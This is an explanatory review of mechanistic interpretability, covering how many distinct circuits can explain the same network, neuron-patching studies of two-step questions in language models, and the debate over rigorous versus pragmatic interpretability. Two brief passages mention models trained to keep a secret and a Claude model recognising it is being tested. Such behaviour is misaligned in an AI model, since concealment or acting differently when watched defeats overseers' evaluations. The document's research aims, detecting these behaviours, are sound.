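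The totals overstate the disagreement, because 85 circuits in a network with six hidden neurons must overlap heavily. The more serious result is that two different algorithms passed the same strict test. The researchers considered choosing the circuit with the fewest parts, but in their experiments this still left more than one explanation. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

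Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, up to about four operations. Language models are much larger than these networks, which suggests they have more interpretations, but they also learn far more tasks, which suggests fewer.

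Nobody can list every possible explanation for a large network, but Méloux and colleagues examined the last few layers of one they had trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

### Testing for alternatives in language models

Yavuz studied the problem in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights. The models answered questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set their activations to the values they had when the model answered only the first step. The model then often stopped at the first step, answering "France" instead of "Paris". This reversed the model's preference between the two answers on 28 of 32 questions, while patching 12 random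 neurons never did.

Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of the 12 neurons. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the preference. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model's lead for the right answer was below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this difference needs a fresh test.

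Each of these subsets can push the model towards the wrong answer, and a small push is enough when the two answers score almost equally. The subsets aren't rival algorithms like the two for XOR, but the result still counts against naming 12 neurons as *the* mechanism. Patching activations from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the lead considerably, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying the wrong one.

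Further experiments can sometimes remove the ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers a network with two parallel pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour. A test that checks only whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour will accept either pathway alone. Adding interventions on single components resolves this case, because removing one pathway from the full network shows that the other can still produce the behaviour.

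Another criticism is that causal abstraction is all or nothing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts it as a necessary condition for a valid interpretation, but objects that by definition a simple model either is an abstraction of a network or is not. This makes it hard to compare partly correct explanations, and most explanations of language models are likely to be only partly correct. Interchange intervention accuracy gives a percentage, but two hypotheses that both score 80% may fail on entirely different inputs.

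### What two position papers ask of researchers

If several explanations can pass a test, researchers could at least report which ones remain. Joshi and colleagues make this part of their proposal in the position paper that applies Pearl's three levels to interpretability. They ask researchers to state three things:

- the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question
- the interventions that the claim covers
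- the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart

For the third addition network, the estimand could be the share of swaps whose results match the prediction. The interventions would copy activations between real inputs. The equivalence class would include both "x and y first" and "y and z first". A researcher explaining Llama's mistake with 9.8 and 9.11 would likewise have to say whether the evidence can distinguish confusion with Bible verses from other kinds of interference.

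Joshi and colleagues illustrate the last requirement with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, which explanations remain depends on the experiments the investigator has run, and listing the remaining explanations helps the investigator choose the next experiment.

The list can include only explanations that somebody has thought of, which was also the problem with confounders in the chest X-rays. Mathematical results can sometimes rule out whole classes of alternatives, but only under assumptions about the data. For example, one method can separate sentiment from topic only if the training texts include cases where one changes without the other.

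Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, focus more on whether an explanation can help fix a model. They argue that debugging requires a unit that keeps the same role in different contexts, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. They point out that many proposed features affect several behaviours at once, or change a behaviour on some inputs but not on similar ones. In one case they cite, a refusal feature that researchers found using chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text.

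The main example is translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires choosing a gender for the doctor. Suppose a model chooses the masculine form, and an investigator finds a neuron that causes this choice. In the example's training data, every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. The neuron might therefore respond to men, or it might respond to doctors, in which case the model is inferring gender from a profession.

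The two interpretations lead to different predictions on new sentences. If the neuron responds to doctors, it should be active when the text states that the doctor is a woman. If it responds to men, it should be active for a male teacher. An investigator who writes down these predictions before running the model on the sentences could be proved wrong.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on whether the resulting claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that none clearly meets all three standards. Probing comes closest, with one "yes" and two "maybes", while attention maps fail all three. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, not experimental results.

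A successful prediction supports an explanation only if rival explanations predict something else. Agarwal and colleagues correctly predicted that steering would switch almost none of Phi's wrong signs. But Phi's wrong signs also had a very large lead, and anyone who knew this could have made the same prediction without their theory about layer types.

### The case for asking less

These standards take a lot of work to meet. Testing every subset of 12 neurons takes 4,096 runs per question, and testing every subset of 30 would take more than a billion. Causal scrubbing needs only one hypothesis at a time, but someone must first write it as a complete diagram of the computation.

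Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later reviewed it in a comment on Redwood Research's post. He still thought its score was the most reasonable measure of how much somebody had explained. But he wrote that few people had adopted the method, partly because it is annoying to implement and partly because it makes explanations look bad, which he thought they deserved. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and added, "I wish we'd never bothered with trying to produce faithful explanations". He now recommends judging methods by whether they help with a practical task. Another commenter replied that causal scrubbing had worked fairly well on very small models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

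In late 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind came to a similar conclusion about practical tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a larger goal. Researchers who want to detect deception, for example, might measure how often a tool helps investigators find a secret that others have trained a model to keep. The team also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail.

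The team's leader, Nanda (2025), defended the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested. In that work, simple steering was more effective than complex methods. Rob Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview with Nanda describes the hope that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be enough if other techniques filled the gaps.

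Méloux and colleagues agree that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is only to predict or control a model. They interpret the dispute over trained directions in GPT-2 this way. A trained direction can be useful for controlling the model even if the model does not normally use it.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that persists outside the task. Several internal explanations could account for the same success, and some would predict failure in new conditions. They cite sparse-autoencoder probes that stopped working when the type of data changed.

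Shao and colleagues' experiment with security tasks supports both sides. Their hint helped Gemini 2.5 Flash find the hidden value, and they could write it without explaining the model's internals. But the same hint hindered Gemini 3.7 Flash. The first result was enough evidence for a developer who wanted to repair only the older model, but reusing the hint on the newer one required another test.

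How much evidence an explanation needs depends on how it will be used. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require only a group of directions that together contain a concept, whereas editing its knowledge requires separating individual elements. They also acknowledge that guarantees about single cases, such as whether a particular output would have been harmful without an intervention, are exceptionally hard to obtain in practice.
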